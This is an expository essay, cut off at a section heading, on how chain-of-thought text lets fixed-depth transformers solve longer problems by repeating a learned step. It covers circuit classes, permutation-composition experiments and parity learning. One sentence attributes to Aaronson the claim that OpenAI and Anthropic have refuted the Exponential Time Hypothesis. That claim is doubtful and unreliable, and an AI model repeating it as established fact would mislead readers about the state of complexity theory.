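# Chain of thought as a way to solve hard problems by repeating easy steps

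## The claim, and the terms it needs

A chain of thought (CoT) is intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer and reads back as input. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the product 7 × 26 as an example. To answer at once, a model must already have learned the product, but if it first writes 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182, it needs only one-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition. Examples like this suggest the general claim that once a model has learned a step on easy problems, it can solve much harder ones by writing that step out more times.

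The claim matters for the oversight of AI systems because reliable labels become scarce as problems get harder. People can check short proofs or small programs and train a model on their verdicts, but when nobody can solve or check a problem, nobody knows which answer to reward. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists easy-to-hard generalization among the proposed solutions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a related proposal, in which people break a hard task into parts that they can judge, and calls it unclear whether such schemes work for research tasks that are hard to supervise. Reliable labels for easy problems are enough if a step learned from them stays correct on hard problems, but any errors there would be the hardest for people to notice.

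### How a transformer produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed stack of layers. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention heads combine information from different positions in the text, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. The output of the top layer is used to predict the next token. Theorists say such a network has constant depth, because the number of layers does not grow with the length of the input. A model that must give its answer in the next token can therefore combine information only a fixed number of times, however long the question is.

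The model then appends the new token to the text and runs the same layers, with the same weights, over the longer text. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) formalizes this as "apply-and-append", in which a function f maps the text x to one token f(x), f(x) is added to the end of x, and the procedure repeats on the new text. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through the written token. A model that writes a hundred tokens before its answer can make a hundred passes in sequence, each starting from what the earlier ones produced.

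A scratchpad is a chain of thought in a fixed format, which a model usually learns from worked examples. A trace is the full sequence of intermediate steps for one problem.

### State, step function and the parity of 1011

In many traces, each line follows from the question and the line before it. The state, s, is the intermediate result passed from one step to the next. The step function, g, maps the question Q and the current state to the next state.

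The standard small example is parity. A string of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and parity 0 if it contains an even number. We can find the parity of 1011 by starting with the state 0 and reading from the left, flipping the state at every 1 and keeping it at every 0.

| Bit read | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

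The trace is (1, 1, 0, 1), and its last entry is the answer: the string has three ones, an odd number.

The update depends on two bits, the old state and the bit just read, so it has only four cases. The new state is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The string 1011 uses three of these cases, and a string of four million bits needs no more than the same four. A direct answer depends on the whole string, and the number of possible strings doubles with every added bit.

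The four cases leave out how the model finds the next bit, since a state of 1 does not indicate which bit to read. Either the state has to include the position, or the model has to work it out from the number of states it has already written, as in the format Cabannes and colleagues used. Finding the bit and updating the state are separate tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

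An instance of a task is harder the more applications of the step function it needs. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, measure length in much the same way, by the number of state transitions between the start and the answer. They also point out that long instances are rare in real collections of proofs and mathematics solutions, so a model will often be given problems longer than most of its training examples. Length generalization means answering correctly on instances longer than any in training. Counting steps does not capture the difficulty of a problem that needs an idea absent from every shorter problem, and repetition alone gives no reason to expect success on it.

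### The claim and its proof

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal version. A task is inductive if one function g generates all its states. From a starting state s₀, we get s₁ = g(Q, s₀), s₂ = g(Q, s₁), and so on up to sₙ = g(Q, sₙ₋₁). The state itself determines when to stop, and the last state contains the answer.

Let ĝ be the step that a model has actually learned, and let ŝₖ be the state it writes after k steps, beginning from ŝ₀ = s₀. Suppose that

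- ĝ(Q, s) = g(Q, s) for every state s in the list s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, and
- the model stops after exactly n steps.

Then the model's answer is correct. The proof is by induction on k. The starting states agree. If the model's state after k − 1 steps is correct, so that ŝₖ₋₁ = sₖ₋₁, then ŝₖ = ĝ(Q, sₖ₋₁) = g(Q, sₖ₋₁) = sₖ. After n steps the model has written sₙ, and it stops.

The argument works for any n, which is why it is appealing. It also requires ĝ to be correct only on the states that the correct trace visits. But it doesn't address whether training produces such a ĝ. Easy training instances give evidence about ĝ only on the pairs of question and state that occur in them, and every pair from a longer question is new. The part of the pair that g uses can still recur. In parity, that part is one bit of state and one bit of input. The claim is strongest for tasks where each step depends on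 a small part of the text that looks the same in short and long problems.

Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, prove a version of the claim that includes training. If the step has finitely many possible inputs and the training data contain all of them, then any function that fits the data is correct on every input, and applying it repeatedly solves instances of any size. This assumes that the model can already identify which elements go into each step. If the data omit some inputs, the guarantee no longer holds. Unless the correct output is the same for every input, some function fits all the training data but is wrong on every omitted input.

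Parity gives an example of such a gap. If every training string contains at most one 1, the case "state 1, bit 1" never occurs, so the rule "write 1 if either bit is 1" fits the data perfectly. On 1011 this wrong rule produces the trace (1, 1, 1, 1), whose last state happens to be correct. On 11 it gives 1, but the right answer is 0.

### The conditions behind the proof

The proof is short because its two assumptions contain most of the difficulty. They break down into seven conditions.

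1. The step must be expressible. A network of constant depth has to be able to compute g within one step of the trace. Researchers use classes of circuits to describe what such a network can compute in a single pass. An inherently serial problem, one believed to need a number of successive operations that grows with the input however many run in parallel, is out of reach without intermediate steps.

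2. The step must be learnable. Weights that compute g may exist without training ever finding them from a realistic number of examples.

3. Each step needs the right inputs. After state 22 the model has to look up bit 23, in a string that may be longer than any it has seen. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) separates this from the update itself: in its setting the learned update is largely insensitive to length, while a longer text adds irrelevant clauses that can draw attention away from the relevant one.

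4. The state must be sufficient. Together with the question, it has to contain everything that the next step uses. To add 29 and 57 by columns, a model that has written the digit 6 also needs the carried 1.

5. The states must be familiar. Hard instances can lead to intermediate results that easy ones never produce, such as much larger numbers. A difference between the states met in training and those met while solving harder instances is a step-level distribution shift.

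6. Errors must be few. The proof assumes that every update is right, whereas a real model has a step accuracy, the probability that a single state update is correct, and this is usually below 1. In parity one wrong update flips every later state until a second error flips them back. The common training method, teacher forcing, trains each step on the correct preceding text and not on the model's own output, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The horizon is the number of steps a model completes without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

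7. The model must take the right number of steps. If every training trace ended by the tenth step, a model may write its end marker there even when the problem has twelve.

A model can fail at a task even when the task easily meets some of these conditions. The parity update is very simple, yet Anil and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on parity scratchpads failed on longer strings.

### Where the idea came from

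The induction argument is older than large language models. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) applied it to the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network that learns from execution traces to call small subprograms. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that a program called itself on the remaining part of the problem. The network's hidden state was reset to zero at each call, so the state held no record of how much work had been done. Proving such a program correct on all inputs requires checking only the base cases and the rules that reduce every other case to them. For tasks such as addition and sorting, these are finite and often few, and Cai and colleagues could verify them directly.

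Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, pursued the same goal without written steps. Their recurrent networks applied one block of layers repeatedly and kept the state in their activations. They trained the networks to output the running parity of 32-bit strings and tested them on 40- and 44-bit strings. With extra iterations at test time, the networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings. Feed-forward networks with 40 to 48 layers, which cannot add iterations, solved 22 to 25% of the 40-bit strings.

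In the same year, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had the model write the state as text. They argued that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot adapt its computation to the difficulty of a problem before it produces an output. Without changing the architecture, they trained models to write the intermediate steps into a "scratchpad". For addition, this held the digits of the sum so far and the current carry. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums, while the accuracy of models with one rose consistently with size.

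The other experiments used polynomials of degree three or less and Python programs. For the programs, the model wrote each executed line followed by the values of all variables.

| Task | Examples given to the model | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | 10,000 for fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python | 3 in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
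| Synthetic Python | 400 programs for fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written Python | 374 tasks for fine-tuning | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Human-written Python | the same, plus 17,000 model-written programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The 26.5% figure depends on a lenient scoring rule, which accepted the right value under the wrong variable name. Under the strict rule, the figure was close to zero. On human-written programs, the scratchpad scored lower than direct answers until the training set grew.

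Only the addition experiment tests the model on harder problems than it was trained on, and its numbers are just two digits longer. The polynomial and Python tests used the same kinds of problem as the training data, so they support only the weaker claim that writing down the state helps. Another experiment comes closer to the induction argument, because the model practiced isolated steps and was then tested on complete traces. When Nye and colleagues first trained the model on about nine million examples of a single line of Python and its effect on the variables, accuracy on whole human-written programs rose from 17.3% to 23.4%. Training on longer traces from another collection of programs helped slightly more (25.2%).

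Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did without the training. They put eight worked solutions in the prompt of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and its accuracy on the GSM8K set of math word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain came on problems with several steps. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but stayed at 94.1% on single-operation problems. They also tested whether extra tokens alone could produce the gain. LaMDA, a smaller model, solved 6.5% of GSM8K with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with a chain of thought, but only 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning. This fits the view that the content of the steps matters, at least for a model prompted in this way.

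Wei and colleagues also ran a small easy-to-hard test. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the worked examples all had two words. With chain of thought, PaLM 540B was almost perfect on two-word names and got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. Ordinary prompting failed on both longer lengths. The procedure carried over to longer inputs, but accuracy fell too steeply between three and four words to fit a fixed error rate per word. If each word had the same independent chance of a mistake, 94.8% at three words would imply about 93% at four.

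## How writing out steps gets past fixed depth

A transformer's depth is fixed, so a longer question gives each layer more positions to process but adds no layers. Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to work out which problems this limit rules out.

### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its one input bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain where each gate needs the previous one's output, regardless of how many other gates run in parallel. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n takes a family of circuits, one for each n. In all four classes below, size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster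 than some fixed power of n.

| Class | Depth | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Are two neighboring bits both 1? |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1 | Is the number of ones odd? |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Do n rearrangements of five objects cancel out? |
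| P/poly | no separate limit | the same as NC1 | Any problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

Each class contains the one above it. AC0 is smaller than TC0 because no AC0 circuit family computes parity, but no one has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

Parity also shows that a problem with a step-by-step solution is not necessarily serial. The trace for 1011 took four steps, but a circuit can pair up the bits, compute the parity of all the pairs at once, and then pair up the results in the same way. A million bits take twenty rounds of pairing. With MAJORITY gates, a circuit can count the ones in a constant number of rounds.

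A single pass of a transformer fits into TC0 because most of what a layer does is add. Attention computes a weighted average over positions, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that threshold circuits can do the sums and divisions in constant depth. The feedforward network does a limited amount of arithmetic at each position. A fixed stack of such layers therefore has constant depth too. The standard result allows the numbers inside the network to have about log n bits, enough to represent a position in a text of length n.

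With a constant number of bits, the network can do less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a constant-depth transformer that rounds after every addition stays within AC0. Their proof treats the running total in a long sum as the state of a small machine. Rounding preserves order: if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after we add the same number to both and round. If the machine receives the same input repeatedly, its total can therefore move in only one direction until it stops changing, so it can't flip back and forth as the parity state does on a run of ones. As a practical example, they note that Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens but uses a number format with no value between 256 and 258, so it cannot average evenly over 257 tokens.

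### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues then proved that a chain of thought removes the limit on depth. If a circuit family has T gates, a constant-depth transformer with constant precision can compute the same function by writing a number of tokens proportional to T. Its embedding size, the number of values it holds at each position, only needs to grow as fast as log n.

The construction numbers the gates so that each comes after its inputs, and the model writes their values in that order. The circuit is stored in the position encodings, the vectors that a transformer adds to tokens to mark their place in the text. The vector at each position holds the type of the next gate and the numbers of its inputs. Attention retrieves the values of those inputs from their positions, the feedforward network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as the next token.

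Li and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit of two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 computes x₃ = NOT x₁, and gate 4 computes x₂ AND x₃, so the circuit outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. On that input, the model does the following.

| Current position | Next gate, from the position encoding | Values that attention fetches | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | NOT of position 1 | 0 | x₃ = 1 |
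| 3 | AND of positions 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | x₄ = 1 |

If x₁ were 1, the model would write 0 for gate 3, and then 1 AND 0 = 0 for gate 4.

In the circuit, the AND gate has depth two because it has to wait for the NOT gate. In the transformer, x₃ has already been written down, so it enters at the bottom layer as an ordinary token, like x₁ and x₂, and the AND gate needs no more layers than the NOT gate did. A circuit with a thousand gates in a row needs a thousand tokens but no extra layers. Li and colleagues use this to explain why a row of dots did not help the model that Wei and colleagues tested: the dots carry no result from one pass to the next.

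This construction supports only part of the claim that a step learned on easy problems will solve hard ones. The model performs the same operation at every position, fetching two values and applying a gate, but the list of gates can change with input length. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each length, and the circuit for 20 bits may have nothing in common with the circuit for 10. A model built this way for short inputs therefore doesn't contain the list of gates for long ones.

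*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) constructs a transformer that uses the same weights at every length. It simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a finite table of rules and tapes of unlimited length, and each token it writes carries out one step of the machine. The finite table serves as the step function g, so the construction is much closer to repeating one learned step.

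Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes a less realistic transformer. Each attention head must divide its weight equally among some tokens and ignore the rest, no position may attend to itself, and each layer must be able to normalize a selected part of its input. The numbers also need more bits as the text grows. The proof uses the normalization to find stored values. Averaging over the text turns a count of 3 into 3/10 at position 10 and 3/20 at position 20, so equal counts become different fractions. If the model pairs 3/10 with 1/10 and 3/20 with 1/20, then scales each pair to length one, the denominators cancel and both pairs become the same vector.

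### How many steps are enough

A chain whose length grows only as log n, where n is the input length, adds very little power. For a 1,000-bit input, such a chain might have ten binary tokens, which allows 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and use its answer. This adds only constant depth, so Li and colleagues conclude that the model stays within AC0 or TC0, depending on its precision. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem on which so few steps would help. This method fails for a chain of n tokens, because a circuit of polynomial size cannot try 2ⁿ possibilities.

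*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) applies the same argument to finding a path through a directed graph. Checking one edge is a lookup that AC0 circuits can do, so the difficulty comes from the number of steps. If a widely believed conjecture about TC0 is true, chains of logarithmic length are not enough to decide, for every graph, whether a path exists.

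A chain of length proportional to n is enough to recognize any regular language. Regular languages are the problems a machine can solve by reading the input once while keeping track of one of a fixed number of states. Parity is an example that needs two states. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to n² is enough to decide whether a path exists in a directed graph. With polynomially many steps, their transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues get the larger class P/poly because they allow a separate network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

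*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) had studied particular problems instead of whole classes of problems. Merrill and Sabharwal credit it with showing that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. Li and colleagues describe another of the paper's results, on a P-complete problem. If constant-depth circuits could solve that problem, they could solve every problem in P.

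### Permutations of five objects

Suppose five numbered cups in a row are rearranged n times, following a list, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. The set of all 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects is called S5. The state is the current order of the cups, and each step applies the next permutation to it. There are only 120 states, so a chain with one step per permutation solves the problem for any n.

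Composing a list of permutations without a chain is hard because order matters. A network can add numbers modulo 7 by counting how often each number occurs and ignoring where. Counting is not enough for permutations, because swapping two of them usually changes the result. We can still compose neighboring pairs in parallel, as with parity, which puts the problem in NC1. In 1986, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five items, the S5 problem, is also as hard as anything in NC1. He showed that an AC0 circuit can translate any NC1 problem into a list of these permutations that restores the original order exactly when the answer is yes. If TC0 circuits could solve S5, then TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

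Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but Altabaa and colleagues still list this as a conjecture in 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture about computational difficulty, which made him slightly less confident that P ≠ NP. If TC0 equals NC1, S5 would no longer separate transformers with a chain of thought from log-precision transformers without one. The separation at constant precision would still hold, because mathematicians have proved that S5 lies outside AC0.

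Composing permutations in S5 is also only weakly serial. Composing a thousand of them in pairs takes ten rounds, so a network with a few dozen layers might manage it in one pass if training found that method. A better example of a long serial computation is iterated squaring, where we start with a number r and square it n times, keeping only the remainder modulo p each time. Cryptographers conjecture that for suitable p, even a very large number of parallel processors cannot do this much faster than by doing n squarings in a row.

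### Are the written steps just extra labels?

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on S5, iterated squaring, addition modulo a fixed number, and the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a circuit described in the input. They trained a model from scratch for each task and length, on up to 64 million freshly generated examples. The experiments therefore test what a model of a given depth can learn at a given length, not whether it generalizes to lengths it wasn't trained on.

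A model trained on chains of thought gets a label for every step, while a model trained only on answers gets one label per problem. The chain-of-thought model might do better just because it receives more information about the task. Li and colleagues compared three settings to separate this effect from the effect of serial computation.

| Setting | What the model learns to predict | Does it read earlier results back? |
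|---|---|---|
| Base | the final answer | no |
| Hint | the running result at each position of the input, up to the final answer | no |
| CoT | the running result at each step after the input, up to the final answer | yes |

In the hint setting for S5, the model must output the composition of the first three permutations as soon as it reads the third, then the composition of the first four, and so on. It gets the same intermediate results as the CoT model, but must produce each in a single pass over the input.

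The labels helped, since the hint setting always beat the base setting. On S5, though, only the models with a chain of thought did well. Without one, accuracy was about 20% at most depths and lengths, which is what a model would get by guessing among the five positions. On iterated squaring, a single-layer model with a chain of thought reached perfect accuracy. Addition modulo 7 was different, as the theory would suggest for a task that can run in parallel. Shallow models in the hint setting did well at moderate lengths, and the chain of thought helped mainly on longer inputs.

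For the CoT setting, Li and colleagues supplied the correct chain and checked whether the model predicted every token in it. A model that passes this test would also write the same chain by itself if it always chose its most likely token, so supplying the chain doesn't make the test easier. The comparison doesn't show why a shallow model fails in the hint setting, which could be because it lacks depth or because training went badly.

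### Removing the chain from a trained model

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) also trained small transformers to compose permutations, with a label at every position, and varied the number of layers. They used A5, the 60 permutations in S5 that an even number of swaps can produce. A constant-depth circuit can rule out half the answers on S5 by computing whether the number of swaps is even, but no constant-depth circuit does noticeably better than chance on long lists from A5.

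Without a chain, the models with two layers kept track of about the first 8 permutations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. The two-layer models stayed near 8 whatever the length of the input. Each time the number of layers doubled, the models tracked a little less than four times as many permutations. This is good evidence that depth was the limit in these models, since they all had the same kind of supervision and the deeper ones got further.

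He and colleagues then took models that had learned to use a chain and replaced the chain just before the answer. If the replacement does not depend on what the model wrote, as with filler tokens, then producing it and giving the answer take a constant number of passes, which together form a constant-depth circuit. The model's accuracy cannot exceed that of the best such circuit, however it was trained.

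On A5, four-layer models with their chains were right every time on lists of up to 128 permutations. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected by chance. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, models scored 71% to 80% on lists of 32 permutations with their chains and again fell to chance without them.

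They ran the same test on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described the permutations as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. With filler or no chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length.

Four rotations are a small fixed number, and a network with dozens of layers has ample depth to compose them, so this collapse is not evidence of the circuit limit. Without a chain, the models did just as badly on two other sets of 60 operations, even though constant-depth circuits can compose those operations in sequences of any length. These models need a chain for this problem, but they may need it only because they never learned in training to solve it in one pass.

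Tests on competition mathematics have the same limitation, since nobody knows how well a constant-depth circuit could do on these problems. He and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and on the American contest AIME. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, but the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. The largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Bigger models solved more problems without a chain, but the share of problems they needed a chain to solve stayed about the same.

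When He and colleagues kept only the first part of the chain of thought from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the model's accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the answer.

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Answer already present in that part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain. The model seems to find the sentence that states the answer and copy it, so the order of the steps no longer matters once the chain is complete. The order may still have mattered a great deal while the model was writing the chain, which shuffling afterwards cannot test.

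### How complete the chain has to be

To test whether a model can do several steps at a time, He and colleagues trained small models on A5 to write only every k-th intermediate result. These models stayed at chance, and only the ones that wrote all n steps solved the task.

Gai and colleagues found a similar threshold in arithmetic modulo 11, a task they took from Feng and colleagues. Each expression had 20 operations, and each step of the chain evaluated the first operation that was ready and replaced it with the result. They trained three-layer transformers to produce only the first L steps. They also ran the same models in a scaffold, an outside program that sampled 16 candidates for each next step, accepted a correct one, and backtracked if all 16 were wrong. The scaffold used an oracle to check the candidates, so it had information that a model working alone lacks. With the scaffold,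 accuracy was high at every L. Without it, models trained on short chains did far worse, and accuracy rose sharply between L = 18 and L = 19. Only the models trained on 19 or 20 steps matched the scaffold's accuracy on their own.

Gai and colleagues interpret this as a gain in expressive power from a longer chain. But circuit theory does not explain why the threshold is so close to the full length. A constant-depth network can do two operations in one pass, because two is a fixed number however long the expression is. On A5, the other four-layer models of He and colleagues tracked about 30 permutations in one pass, so that architecture could easily have skipped an occasional intermediate result. More likely, the models did not learn the larger step during training. Combining the current state with one element of A5 involves 60 × 60 = 3,600 cases, and combining it with two involves 216,000.

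### What the constructions leave open

The theorems about what a chain of thought makes possible show that suitable weights exist, usually by describing them, and do not involve training data or an optimizer. The limits on a single pass, by contrast, apply to every setting of the weights, including any that training could reach.

Altabaa and colleagues found this asymmetry when they compared seven theories of single-pass transformers with experiments. Predictions that a task was hard were correct much more often than predictions that a task was easy. They attribute this partly to many of the "easy" predictions relying on handcrafted weights, which training may not find. He and colleagues give a clear example with another of their sets of 60 operations. A constant-depth circuit can compose these operations perfectly, but without a chain their trained models reached only 25% accuracy on lists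 of 128. The models had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the operations and did no better than chance on the rest.

Parity is in TC0, and each step of computing it has only four cases. Yet the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained to give a string's parity in one pass could not even fit their training data. The researchers take this as a sign that optimization failed before any limit on expressive power mattered.

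## Why one step is easier to learn than the whole task

Gradient descent trains a network by measuring its error on some examples, calculating how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. This works only if partial progress lowers the error. On some multi-step tasks it doesn't, because a network that has found all but one of the relevant facts still guesses no better than chance. Training on a correct trace helps because each line has its own error to reduce, and a line often depends on only a few tokens.

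### How many tokens give a hint

Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty with the globality degree. This is the smallest number k of input positions whose tokens, combined with counts of how often each token occurs in the whole input, give at least a little information about the answer. The positions must be the same for every input. The tokens and counts together must have mutual information with the answer of at least 1/nᶜ, where n is the number of tokens in the input and c is some constant. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The definition includes the counts because a transformer that attends equally to every position already has them.

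Suppose the answer is the parity of k particular bits in an n-bit string, with k at most n/2, and the model has to learn which bits matter. If they are bits 2, 5 and 7, then the answer is still equally likely to be odd or even when only bits 2 and 5 are known. Any k − 1 of the relevant bits are independent of the answer, and the number of ones in the string does not help predict it, so the globality degree is k.

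Suppose the model writes the running parity after each relevant bit. Abbe and colleagues write bits as +1 and −1, so the running parities become running products. Each new product depends on the previous product and one more bit. A trace's globality degree is the highest globality degree of any entry in it, so the degree falls from k to 2.

The second example, the cycle task, has no such simple pattern in the input. The model receives a shuffled list of the edges of a graph with 2n vertices and has to decide whether a path connects two marked vertices. In half the cases, the graph consists of two separate cycles of length n with one marked vertex in each. In the other half, it is a single cycle of length 2n, and the marked vertices are n edges apart. Any n − 1 edges have the same distribution in both cases, because n − 1 edges are too few to complete a cycle of length n. The globality degree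 is therefore at least n.

Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters to answer directly. The number of training steps needed for 95% accuracy rose roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed when n was 7 or more (graphs with at least 14 vertices), even after 100,000 steps with 512 new examples each, about 51 million graphs in total. But on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Further tests suggested that it had learned a shortcut, since vertices with many edges are more likely to be connected.

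With a search trace, the model starts at one marked vertex and writes down each vertex it reaches until it finds the other marked vertex or returns to the start. The globality degree drops to 3, because the current vertex and the two ends of the first edge in the list give a slight hint about the next vertex, which is all the definition requires. That edge is usually the wrong one, but about once in 2n cases it starts at the current vertex, and its other end is the next vertex. Transformers trained on these traces learned the task easily as n grew.

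### Scratchpads without labels

A model given room to write and trained only on final answers could in principle invent its own trace. Abbe and colleagues call this an agnostic scratchpad, and their result for it is negative. They proved some of their claims and conjectured others.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The cycle task has globality degree at least n, or 3 with a search trace | proved |
| Transformers can efficiently learn to beat chance exactly when the globality degree is constant | conjectured |
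| Without a scratchpad, training fails on a variant of the cycle task | proved, under assumptions about training |
| An unsupervised scratchpad does not change which tasks are learnable | conjectured |
| Training fails on the same variant even with an unsupervised scratchpad | proved, under similar assumptions |

In this variant, the graph has either one cycle of length 3n or three cycles of length n, and the model must decide whether three marked vertices lie on the same cycle. The proofs assume a polynomial-size network that starts from random weights and is trained by gradient descent, with either noisy gradients or limited-precision weights. Intuitively, an untrained model fills its scratchpad with text that contains no information about the answer. Changing one token doesn't improve the answer, so training has no useful gradient to follow.

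This is consistent with the theorems about expressive power, since weights that produce a useful trace do exist. The proofs don't cover pretrained models, which have learned many steps before reinforcement learning from final answers begins.

The conjecture that a low globality degree is enough for learning has weaker support. The parity of a whole string has a low degree, because the number of ones determines it, yet the small transformers that Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained failed to learn it. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about growth rates for an idealized transformer, but it shows that a low degree doesn't guarantee learning in practice.

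### Learning parity from labeled steps

Wies and colleagues showed that recurrent networks can learn the parity of a hidden subset of bits in a polynomial number of training steps if the loss includes the intermediate states and training uses teacher forcing. Kim and Suzuki built on this result in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025). They worked out how labels for the intermediate steps change the gradient, and proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the same task in a single gradient update.

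The input has d bits, of which k matter. The trace combines these k bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. With bits written as +1 and −1, the average of two bits is 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they agree. A fixed function in the network maps 0 to −1 and both other values to +1, which gives the product of the two bits. Because this rule is built in, the model only has to learn which two earlier tokens to combine for each entry.

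Before training, attention is spread evenly over all earlier tokens. The gradient for one entry, x, contains averages over the training examples of products such as x·a·b, where a and b are earlier tokens. If a and b are the correct pair, then x = a·b and the product is 1 in every example. For other pairs, the product is +1 about as often as −1, so its average is close to zero. With somewhat more than d² examples, the average for the correct pair is clearly larger than the others, and one large update moves the attention to that pair.

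Training on final answers gives no such signal. With 64 bits of which 32 matter, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. Their parities are uncorrelated with one another over random inputs, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is the right one, and a little noise hides the difference. Kim and Suzuki derived a lower bound on the number of gradient updates from this. The bound assumes that an adversary chooses the noise, and it covers only methods that learn from gradients averaged over examples. The final answers contain enough information to identify the subset, but gradient descent has trouble extracting it. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds the subset from about d examples in about d³ operations.

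They also trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. When the answer depended on 32 of those bits, the model trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. A model that had labels for every step, but used its own earlier outputs as inputs during training, got better at the early steps and never beat chance on the answer. It solved the task with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier steps as inputs, or with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced informative values. Labels were not enough in this experiment because the model could learn a later step only once its inputs were correct.

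Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that a one-layer transformer can represent these parities without a chain of thought. But learning them from answers alone takes a number of examples exponential in k if training has limited memory and makes only a fixed number of passes over the data. When the running parities are given as labels, the number of examples needed is almost linear in the length of the input.

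Their explanation is close to Kim and Suzuki's. Given the current running parity, exactly one input bit is correlated with the next running parity. Training first picks up this correlation and then concentrates attention on that bit. If the only label is the final parity of two or more bits, no single bit is correlated with it. In experiments on 30-bit strings, the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with k without a trace and linearly with a trace. Repeated passes over the same data helped the models without traces, which the theorem does not rule out.

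### The hardest step sets the difficulty

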